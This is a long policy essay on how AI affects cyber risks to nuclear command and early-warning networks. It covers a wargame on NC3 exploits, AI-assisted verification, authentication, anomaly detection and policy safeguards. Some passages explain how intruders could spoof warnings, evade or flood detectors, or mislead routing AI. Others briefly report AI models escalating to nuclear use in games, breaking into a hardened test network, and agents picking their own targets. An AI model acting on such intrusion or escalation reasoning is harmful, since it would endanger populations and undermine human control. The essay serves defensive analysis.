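A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might try to convince one of them that the other had attacked. Strategists call a nuclear war provoked by a third party a catalytic nuclear war. During the Cold War, they feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into such a war, but none did.

Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that new technology makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible because the third party provoking it would no longer need a nuclear weapon. It could interfere with early-warning satellites and radars, or spread false information during a crisis. Johnson thinks less sophisticated groups could not yet carry out such an attack on a warning system, but expects AI to make it easier. He also thinks people overloaded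 with information and working with unfamiliar technology are more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgements.

His main example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

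The episode shows that crude fake news can fool a senior official into making a nuclear threat in public, but it is weak evidence that anyone could fool a government into a nuclear launch. A minister can post on Twitter without checking anything, while officers in past false alarms checked their sensors before doing anything irreversible. A third party would have to get past those checks, make the victim blame the intended country, and keep the deception from being discovered before the launch.

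A crisis would make the second of these tasks easier. Gartzke and Lindsay expect a victim to have few suspects during a nuclear stand-off, which helps it identify the attacker if the obvious suspect is guilty but is dangerous if someone else has planted the evidence. The third party may not want a war, since a country that was only spying on a nuclear network could be discovered during the crisis and mistaken for the victim's main enemy.

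Few governments would gain from a nuclear war between two other countries, since the fallout and economic collapse would probably reach them too. Fanatical groups may care less about that, and openly available AI models could give them some of the hacking skill they lack.

### Why cyber attacks seldom escalate

The record of cyber operations has been fairly peaceful, despite the theories of escalation. Schneider's 2026 article surveys studies of past cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, and people's reactions to cyber attacks in wargames and survey experiments. None of these methods has linked cyber operations to more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seem to have eased tensions.

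Researchers offer several reasons why cyber attacks might not set off a conflict. Most do little physical damage, and they provoke less anger than bombs. They are also hard to prepare and keep ready, which makes them poor tools for making threats. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider recalled that people in the early 2010s had expected cyber attacks to set off conflicts, but she found otherwise in her games. "You don't drop a cyberattack and then something explodes," she said. Victims first have to work out whether they are looking at an attack or a fault, which gives them time to calm down.

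Secrecy may also help prevent escalation. Lonergan argues in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that when an attacker can plausibly deny an operation, both governments have room to avoid a public confrontation. Attackers also have a reason to hold back, because they could lose access they use for spying if an operation is too aggressive. But Lonergan makes an exception for threats to nuclear command networks, which could cause inadvertent escalation under a narrow set of conditions.

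There are good reasons for that exception. An attack that might leave a country unable to retaliate is serious even if nothing explodes. A government that thinks missiles may be on the way has minutes to work out what has happened, while investigators of an ordinary cyber attack can take weeks. Past attackers also presumably avoided the targets they thought most likely to start a war. Attacks on power grids and government offices may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if someone attacked a launch network.

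The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) notes that there is no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and warns policymakers against counting on such operations as a way out of a crisis. The peaceful record is a good reason to doubt that every intrusion will lead to retaliation. But there are no known attacks on nuclear command in such a crisis, so researchers have turned to games.

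### The 2023 wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran their game from 2018 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions online, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and at the US Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team formed a cabinet of four to six players, who divided up roles such as head of state and defence minister.

Every team governed Our State, a nuclear power whose neighbour, Other State, was equally strong. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and declared the region its own. It threatened to defend its claim by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

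The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions:

- an exploit against Other State's NC3 and a vulnerability in the team's own;
- an exploit only;
- a vulnerability only;
- neither.

Teams with the exploit read that it had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. They also read that the access might not last and that Other State might eventually trace the attack. Teams with the vulnerability read almost the same description of an exploit Other State held against them, and learned that it was unclear how to fix the flaw.

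The two scenarios took about three hours. In each one, the teams ticked actions on a list of 16, wrote a plan and filled in surveys. They had no live opponent, and their choices in the first scenario did not affect the second. This made the teams easy to compare, but the game recorded only what they planned to do and could not show how an enemy would have responded.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Teams with an exploit were more likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Of those with only an exploit, 41% did so, as did 38% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability, compared with 28% in each of the other two groups. Among teams with only an exploit, 45% used it, about twice the share among teams that also had a vulnerability. This difference suggests that fear of a similar attack restrained some of the teams with a vulnerability.

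That restraint largely disappeared in the second scenario, which 97 teams played.

| What the team had | Teams | Used the exploit | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 82% (about 20 teams) | 21% (5 teams) |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% (24 teams) | 11% (3 teams) |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | Had none | None |
| Neither | 24 | Had none | None |

The team counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. They add up to eight teams that used nuclear weapons, but the article's overall rate of 9% implies nine.

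The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. If having an exploit made no difference to nuclear use, there would be about a 0.4% probability that all eight teams that used nuclear weapons were among the 50 with an exploit. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time. The game therefore gives little reason to think that teams with an exploit are less likely to use nuclear weapons if they also have a vulnerability.

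Most teams refused to use nuclear weapons, even when an enemy had an army on their territory and might launch a nuclear attack. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported that the rest of the cabinet had "overruled and impeached" its head of state.

### Confidence was more dangerous than fear

None of the 23 teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although the use-it-or-lose-it argument predicts that vulnerable teams would be the quickest to fire. They were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario. In the surveys, 60% of their players in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted their own weapons would work. No team's written plan gave fear of a cyber attack as a reason for nuclear use.

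The cyber exploit, by contrast, was part of 39 of the 43 plans that teams wrote in the second scenario to attack Other State's nuclear forces or control systems. Twenty of these plans relied on the exploit alone, and 19 combined it with other measures, such as air strikes or special forces raids. Players most often said they used it to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it was less likely to cause escalation than other options because it was covert.

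Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit was more dangerous than fear of the vulnerability. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a temporary cyber advantage creates pressure to attack by other means before the advantage disappears. A team that believed it had briefly disabled the enemy's missiles had a reason to bomb them immediately.

It is less clear that the players were overconfident. The organisers had told them that the exploit would probably work, so a team that used it may simply have believed its briefing. The better evidence is that players trusted the exploit but played down the vulnerability, even though the two descriptions were nearly identical. Some teams also planned to patch a flaw that they had no known way to fix.

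A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit, or about 15 of 47, also included a cyber attack on Other State's NC3 in their plans. Schneider and colleagues see this as further evidence of overconfidence. However, the list of actions may have encouraged this choice, because it included "Cyber Attack on Nuclear C3" even for teams without the means to carry one out. Some teams did more than select the option from the list, and one without an exploit built its whole plan around such an attack.

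### Handing over the decision to launch

Fear of a cyber attack was itself dangerous. It led many vulnerable teams to predelegation, which means giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Others wanted to automate the launch decision. Either measure could allow a launch even if an enemy cut the link between the president and the missiles.

Giving commanders launch orders in advance can strengthen deterrence if the enemy knows about it, because an exploit that blocks launch orders is little use against a commander who already has them. Several teams intended their arrangements to signal this to the enemy. One wanted to emphasise "dead hand" orders, which would let its forces retaliate even if the leadership could not give a command.

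But each additional person who can order a launch adds another chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose 20 commanders have the authority and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding during a crisis that the conditions for launch are met. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The conditions teams set for nuclear use can also be reckless. In the first scenario, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that order, a cyber attack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war, as could an ordinary computer fault that a commander mistook for an attack. Another team, with only a vulnerability, planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

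Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams chose predelegation or automation. Neither was on the list of actions, so the evidence comes from what teams wrote in their plans and surveys. It shows that some people find these ideas attractive under pressure, but not how common the choice would be.

### How well would the result hold up in a real crisis?

The organisers deliberately made the exploit very powerful. They admit that such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a country has built a highly centralised command network with very few backups. They chose a worst case because, if even this exploit had changed nothing, weaker ones could safely be ignored. It did have an effect, so the result doesn't show how players would treat an exploit a real government might have. A leader could be much less tempted by an exploit that might stop only half the missiles.

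The game also did not test how a government behaves during an attack on its network. Vulnerable teams knew that Other State could disable their launch system, but they never saw a screen go blank or lost contact with a submarine. Their restraint counts against the idea that knowing about a weakness is enough to make leaders strike first, but leaders whose communication links were failing one after another might behave differently. The game did not test Acton's argument about entanglement either, because teams knew that the exploit was aimed at nuclear command and there was no attack on shared systems for them to misinterpret.

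Only 16% of players had nuclear expertise and 15% had cyber expertise, although more than half were senior professionals. The shortage of specialists may not have affected the results much. Of the 48 teams in the second scenario that included a nuclear expert, six used nuclear weapons, a slightly higher share than among all teams. Schneider told The Record that cyber and nuclear experts played the crises very similarly and differed mainly in the details. However, no player faced real consequences, and 71% were American, so the results may not describe how leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Islamabad would act.

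Our State and Other State were equally strong, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about unequal opponents. In the surveys, at least 40% of players thought they would have used more cyber operations against either a stronger or a weaker enemy. They were guessing about a game they had not played, but their answers suggest that equal forces may have limited the use of cyber weapons.

Finally, the game did not include AI, either as a source of exploits or as an adviser. A separate set of games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI in national security, with no observable effect on their strategies. But those games took place in early 2023 and tested a general difference in AI capability, which is much less tempting than a specific means of disabling an enemy's missiles.

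Games in which language models take the place of leaders do not fill the gap because, as an article in the defence-policy website War on the Rocks points out, they produce data about language models and not about people. The games are more relevant to governments that ask the models for advice. Schneider told The Record that models often respond much as people would, but that in some of her research they turned to nuclear weapons early in a conflict.

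If the 2023 result holds, AI could raise the risk simply by giving more governments an exploit they are confident in. AI might also lead governments to use their exploits sooner. If defenders use AI to repair their networks faster, a leader with a working exploit will have less time to use it or check whether it still works.

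## Can AI protect nuclear communications from hacking and spoofing?

AI can make nuclear communications harder to break into, mainly by finding flaws for engineers to repair and by proving that software lacks certain faults. It helps much less against false data from a genuine source, and it cannot rule out the presence of an intruder. AI contributes more to some of a network owner's five main defences than to others.

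| Defence | What it can stop or reveal | What it misses | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws | Break-ins that use a flaw the search found | Stolen passwords, doctored parts, undiscovered flaws | Large |
| Machine-checked proofs | Every fault of a stated kind in a program | Other faults, and faults in the hardware | Large |
| Message authentication | Forged or altered messages | False data from a genuine sender; jamming | Small, and AI may weaken the codes |
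| Anomaly detection | Unusual behaviour | An intruder who behaves normally | Large, but with many false alerts |
| Independent links and sensors | The loss or corruption of one of them | A flaw they all share | Small |

### Finding flaws first

An AI model can read a program's code, look for mistakes that an intruder could use, test suspected flaws on a copy and draft a repair. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineer at Anthropic used the company's Claude Opus 5.5 model to repair one of the company's own software packages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of repairs.

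The owner of a network has several advantages over an intruder in this search. It has the original code and the real settings, and it can experiment on a spare copy without hiding. The owner of an isolated network can also install powerful computers inside it, while an intruder would have to use the equipment already there.

Even so, finding most of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose a network has 50 usable flaws and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. The attacker is practically certain to find at least one. If the owner repairs 45 of them, the attacker still has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the other five.

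The owner does better if both sides use similar AI models, because the attacker's model is likely to miss the same flaws the owner's model missed. If that reduced the attacker's chance of finding each of the five remaining flaws to 2%, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10%. The owner therefore needs models at least as good as the attacker's.

### Proving that a fault is absent

Testing shows only how a program handles the inputs somebody tried. An input of just 16 bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can try them all. Formal verification covers every input. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it.

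Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported a much faster method in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. They worked on 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would finish normally on any input below a set size. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program checked them.

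EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered inputs of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), and Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is harder to prove than the absence of crashes.

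This method could suit nuclear systems because nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and is small enough for people to verify. The method also works on compiled code, the form of a program that a machine runs. That might help with old military software if its original code is lost, though someone would first have to write a mathematical description of the old processor.

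The guarantee is narrow, however. The proofs assume each program does one thing at a time, on a particular kind of processor and with a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. They also assume the hardware behaves as described, so they cannot cover a doctored chip. Similarly, a proof about NORAD's software would not have ruled out the hardware fault that the Pentagon blamed for the false warnings of June 1980.

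A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. A warning program could meet a "never crashes" specification and still display a missile that does not exist. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue that writing the specification has become the hardest part now that AI can do much of the proving. Cryptographer Matthew Green similarly writes in the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that it often takes a human expert to check that a theorem states the intended property.

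*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) measured how large this problem can be. Claude Opus 4.7 used a published method to write programs for a standard set of coding tasks, and the checker accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% did not state what the result should be, and only 1.9% had such a statement tied to a definition in the specification. The checker had mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a statement can be meaningful without that tie. But even when their own system required one, 11–15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

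An official who hears that nuclear software is "verified" should ask what the proof covers. The best candidates for such a proof are probably small programs with a clear job, such as one that reads incoming messages in a fixed format and rejects everything else. Engineers can specify that job completely, and the program sits where an intruder's data would arrive.

### Who sent the message, and is it true?

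Cryptographic authentication lets a receiver check where a message came from and whether anyone has changed it. In the simplest version, the sender and receiver share a secret number called a key. The sender uses a formula to compute a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Someone without the key can only guess, and a guess at a 64-bit tag succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Adding a time or serial number to each message lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

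This is a strong defence against spoofing on radio and satellite links. Wilmer and Moore describe a 2025 exercise in Las Vegas in which hackers took over a simulated government satellite and locked out its operators. Wilmer and Moore want satellites to authenticate the data they send and to accept only secure updates, but warn that these features are often cut when budgets shrink because they do not improve measured performance.

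A valid authentication tag proves that someone with the key sent exactly this message, but not that the message is true. The false launch reports of 1983 would have passed any authentication check because they came from the Soviet satellites. An intruder inside a radar's computer could also change the data before the computer adds the tag. In 1980, a fault at NORAD put twos in place of zeros in warning messages. If those messages had been tagged, receivers would have rejected them if the fault had changed them after tagging, but accepted them if it had changed them before.

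If the central computers that merge data from many sensors tag only their own summaries, the officers who receive them can confirm where the summaries came from but not that they match what the sensors reported. The computers could instead pass on each sensor's original report with its original tag. An intruder in those computers could still withhold reports, but could not forge one without the sensor's key.

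Authentication can also block a genuine launch order. The order fails the check if static has damaged it or if the crew has an outdated key, and the crew cannot tell a damaged order from a forgery. This is another example of the tension in the "always/never" standard, though sending the order repeatedly reduces it.

AI adds little to authentication. Hays quotes the US defence act for 2025, which names "the validation of communication from command authorities" among the safeguards that AI should not compromise. AI can also make older checks less reliable, because programs can now imitate a particular person's voice well. Warning-system crews fall back on the telephone when their data links fail, so a voice report needs a secret code as well as a familiar voice.

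### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Authentication relies on mathematics that AI may be able to break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government.

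The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. It urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

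Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography, but he did not give details. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the official advice that common elliptic-curve systems were probably broken or much weaker than believed, but that RSA might do as a stopgap.

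Nobody has shown that the findings affect any nuclear system. Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret, which is essential on the internet but less so in a military network, where operators can hand out keys in advance. In Blair's account, launch crews compare the codes in an order with codes they already hold, which may not involve public-key cryptography. The computers around them may be more exposed, since software suppliers commonly use public-key signatures to show that an update is genuine. The NSA's advice probably applies to NC3 in any case, because the legal definition of a national security system includes systems for commanding military forces.

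A weakness in public-key cryptography could let an attacker read secret messages or forge signatures. Reading is the more urgent problem because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching to a new algorithm cannot protect messages already recorded. It can prevent forgery if a country switches in time, because a forged signature works only while receivers still accept the old algorithm.

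Switching takes years, however. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that a presidential order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027. The Pentagon's first step is making people aware of the switch, according to *Unraveling the Pentagon’s quantum problem* (Williams, 2026).

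Old equipment will be the hardest part of the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA told owners to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. A satellite with its algorithm built into the hardware might have to keep using it until a replacement reaches orbit. If a command post switches before a submarine does, the submarine may reject a real order. If both accept old and new algorithms for a while, an attacker can keep exploiting the old one.

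The new algorithms may not be permanent either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though the result affected no system in use. Otto reports that Anthropic then published work, unrelated to the secret findings, that weakened the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. This work did not break the standards in practice, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Buyers of nuclear communications equipment therefore need to be able to replace its algorithms more than once.

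Green, quoted by Willison (2026), saw a benefit in AI getting good at breaking codes just as the world was choosing new ones, because people could discard weak candidates before relying on them. This helps websites, which can change their algorithms quickly, more than a nuclear network that will still be using the old ones in 2030.

The findings may also worry other nuclear powers. The companies informed the US government first, and the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Russia and China cannot check what the NSA has learned and may assume that their own communications are compromised.

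### A thousand false alerts a day

Patches and authentication do not stop an intruder who has stolen a technician's password, but anomaly detection might. The software learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual, such as a maintenance computer that suddenly contacts a radar's controls. On a radio link, it can check a signal's strength, direction and timing, since a false signal from a nearby transmitter is unlikely to match a real one from a satellite in all three. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Space Force Colonel Ryan Rose suggested at a 2025 conference that AI could help by spotting trends in cybersecurity data.

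A patient intruder can avoid detection by copying what a real technician does. If an intruder was already present when the software began learning, the software may classify the intruder's activity as normal.

False alerts are a bigger problem because intrusions are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events. On a network with a million events a day, it raises 1,000 false alerts daily. If one event a day is a real intrusion, only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If there is only one intrusion a year, staff must check roughly 370,000 alerts to find it. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take 21 people working eight hours a day.

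| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real, with one intrusion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because all 1,000 false alerts would remain. Flagging fewer harmless events would make a large difference, and a second AI system could do this by investigating each alert. If it dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would have about 11 alerts a day to check, and about 9% would be real. This assumes that the second system does not make the same mistakes as the first.

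Nuclear networks may also be easier to monitor than office networks. They have fewer users, and much of their traffic follows a fixed format, so fewer harmless events look unusual. With 10,000 events a day, the original detector would raise only ten false alerts.

A crisis would undo some of this advantage. Staff log in at unusual hours, commanders test backup links, and forces move to higher alert. All of this looks abnormal to software trained on peacetime activity. If the million daily events doubled and the rate of false alerts tripled, the detector would raise 6,000 false alerts a day, or about 125 in the half hour a long-range missile takes to arrive, compared with about 21 in peacetime.

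Officers might ignore the alerts, including a real one, or take a false alert as a sign that an enemy was disabling their network before a strike, even if no enemy had acted. An intruder could encourage either reaction by setting off alerts on purpose. Officers also could not assure a worried president that the network was secure if the detector always had alerts waiting to be checked.

Wilmer and Moore want space systems to treat ambiguity "as a signal" rather than dismiss it as noise. That is good advice for engineers with time to investigate, but in a warning centre it could produce this flood of alerts. It would be safer to send alerts to a separate team and tell warning officers only about those the team has confirmed or cannot rule out.

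The owner also has to decide what the software may do by itself. Automatically disconnecting a suspicious computer stops an intruder within seconds, but a false alert could cut off a working radar when it is most needed. Switching to a backup line while keeping the first one open contains an intruder more slowly but is much easier to reverse.

### Separate links and sensors

Independent links and sensors can catch false data from a genuine source, which authentication misses. But this defence also depends on authentication, because without it a single intruder could forge reports from both a radar and a satellite.

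Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs US bombers and land-based missiles, wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a launch order. Trevithick quotes him describing signals "going in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, in which case no human operator could tell which route was safest.

AI that chooses the path for each message could get an order through a damaged network, but it would also become a new target. An intruder could feed it false reports about which links were safe and steer orders towards one they could block. Good authentication would stop the intruder from changing the order, but not from delaying or blocking it. A simpler method is to send the order over every available link and have the crew act on the first copy that passes authentication. This uses more capacity, but not much, because launch orders are very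 short.

Neuman accepted that AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it", and wanted a person to make sure the data was right. That person would need a separate source to compare the data with, as with merged warning data.

AI could also make supposedly separate systems more alike. If engineers use the same model to write or check the software for a main link and its backup, the model may leave the same flaw in both. Using different models or different teams would preserve some of the backup's independence.

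### Does AI help the attacker or the defender more?

The companies that build the best models expect AI to help both attackers and defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of the companies sell AI for cyber defence, so they have a commercial interest in the warning.

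Whether AI can protect nuclear networks depends largely on how long repairs take. AI speeds up the search for flaws, but engineers must still test each repair, certify it and install it on equipment that may be underground or in orbit. Suppose a defender takes 12 months to find a flaw and 12 more to repair it, while an attacker takes 24 months to find the same flaw and build an exploit. The repair arrives just in time. If AI makes the defender's search and the attacker's work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up repairs, the attacker is ready after about 2 months and the defender after about 13. The network is open to attack for nearly 11 months, although AI helped both sides equally. Cutting the repair time from 12 months to 3 would reduce that gap to less than 2 months.

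The attacker still needs a way into the network, which may be isolated. But the example suggests that certifying fixes faster could protect a nuclear network more than finding flaws better. AI may also speed up certification, if regulators learn to accept machine-checked proofs in place of some testing.

Skipping the tests would be dangerous. If each patch had a 0.5% chance of causing a serious fault, 100 patches would have a 39% chance of causing at least one. Two of NORAD's false alarms, in 1979 and 1980, arose during testing or fault-finding. A defender could test each patch on a complete duplicate of the system before installing it on the live one, but many old systems probably have no exact duplicate.

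Old hardware can make nuclear communications both easier and harder to defend. Hays notes that many parts of the US network began as analogue equipment, and that moving to digital technology introduces cyber weaknesses the older equipment did not have. But old digital equipment may have too little memory to run monitoring software or new cryptography. Replacing it lets engineers include formal proofs and replaceable cryptographic algorithms from the start. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, argues that security could then depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of rushing to patch them. That is realistic for a small new program, but not yet for a whole network with decades of older code.

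Defensive AI is also a new target for attackers. A system that monitors a whole network must be able to read most of its traffic, and if it can disconnect computers, so can an intruder who controls it. Its list of the network's unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy. It also needs updates from outside the network. Schneider's warning about hubs applies to such a system as much as to the centres that merge sensor data. Owners can limit the danger by letting the AI observe but not act, and by keeping its findings on a separate network.

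Over the next few years, AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders on old equipment that owners cannot repair quickly, provided the attackers can reach it. Defenders could gain more on systems they are building now, because they can choose simple designs and prove important properties before anyone depends on them. Countries with less money or weaker AI will find this harder and may keep the old weaknesses for longer.

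Defenders are least protected against an attacker who only wants to create doubt. If investigators found traces of an intrusion, a proof that the software was sound would not show that the system could be trusted, because the intruder might have used a stolen password. Officers would need another way to check warnings and pass on orders during the investigation.

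## What could limit these operations?

A nuclear-armed state can reduce the danger on its own by reviewing its nuclear systems, separating its networks, requiring senior approval for intrusions and giving its leaders more time to decide. A mutual pledge not to hack one another's NC3 would address the threat more directly, but no government could check that its rivals were keeping it, and the pledge would conflict with US left-of-launch policy. Existing promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not restrict hacking.

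| Proposal | What it would change | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | A state looks for ways its own weapons could be used by mistake | Findings age quickly, or nobody acts on them |
| Separate networks | An attack on conventional forces no longer touches nuclear systems | High cost; fewer backup routes |
| High-level approval | A leader weighs the risks before anyone enters a rival's NC3 | Intruders may not know a system is nuclear |
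| More decision time | Officers can check a suspect warning | A real attack may destroy missiles in their silos |
| Non-interference pledge | Rivals stay out of each other's NC3 | Cheating is hard to detect |
| Crisis link | Leaders can ask each other about an alarm or intrusion | The other side may lie or not answer |
| Human control | A person decides whether to launch | Someone may have deceived that person |

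### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear danger, describes an early example. In the early 1990s, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney asked Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to chair an independent review of US nuclear command. The review led to new safeguards, but the United States did not conduct another for three decades.

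Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the early-warning systems in the defence act for 2022. One of the review's aims was to prevent nuclear use after a false warning. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

A state can hold such a review without negotiating with anyone, so it can do this even when relations with its rivals are terrible. NTI and its partners have held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia is not on that list, but Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, joined a 2023 call for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review.

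NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) called for new fail-safe reviews that cover AI. It argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Reviewers would also have to look beyond command networks, because AI used in intelligence analysis or targeting can shape what leaders believe in a crisis. AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI, so the reviews would need expertise from both fields.

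A review's main weakness is that it goes out of date. The US review ended two years before AI models broke into the hardened Zero Energy test network. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold during a two-year review. Frequent tests of the most exposed systems would help, along with full reviews every few years.

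A review doesn't repair the weaknesses it finds, and its list of them would be very valuable to spies. A review also doesn't limit what a state does to other countries' networks, unless its mandate includes the state's own cyber operations.

### Separating nuclear and conventional networks

If nuclear warnings and orders had their own network, an enemy could attack the conventional one without appearing to prepare a nuclear strike. Jacquelyn Schneider writes in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review) that during the Cold War everyone knew what America's warning satellites were for, and so knew that attacking them would be highly escalatory. Many of today's sensors also track things like shipping and weather, which makes it harder to tell what an attacker was aiming at.

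Full separation would mean buying duplicate satellites and links for a network that already costs more than $15 billion a year. It would also remove backup routes that could carry a launch order if the nuclear links failed. And a purely nuclear network would show an enemy planning a first strike what to attack.

A cheaper compromise would be to separate only a small core, such as one line from each main type of sensor and one route for launch orders. In 2017, the Defense Science Board similarly proposed a "thin line" of strike systems with special protection against cyberattack, but this included both nuclear and conventional weapons, so it would protect the core without separating it.

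### Who approves an intrusion?

A government could forbid its hackers to enter a rival's NC3 without approval from its head of government or defence minister. Under the Pentagon's 2017 paper, the president is expected to approve peacetime left-of-launch operations that amount to a use of force, but the paper does not rule out preparing for them without that approval. A stricter rule would require approval just to gain access, because a victim who finds an intruder cannot tell whether an attack will follow.

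Before approving an intrusion, a leader could ask what the victim would conclude if they found it, whether the code could spread, and whether the same information is available elsewhere. Approval could also expire after a set period, such as six months, so that access does not continue just because nobody has reviewed it.

The rule fails if the intruders don't know that a system serves nuclear forces. AI agents that choose their own targets make this more likely, so they would need instructions to stop and ask a person when they reach an unfamiliar military system. Leaders might also approve intrusions too readily, given how much the exploit appealed to wargame players. Assigning an adviser to argue against each intrusion might help.

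### More time to decide

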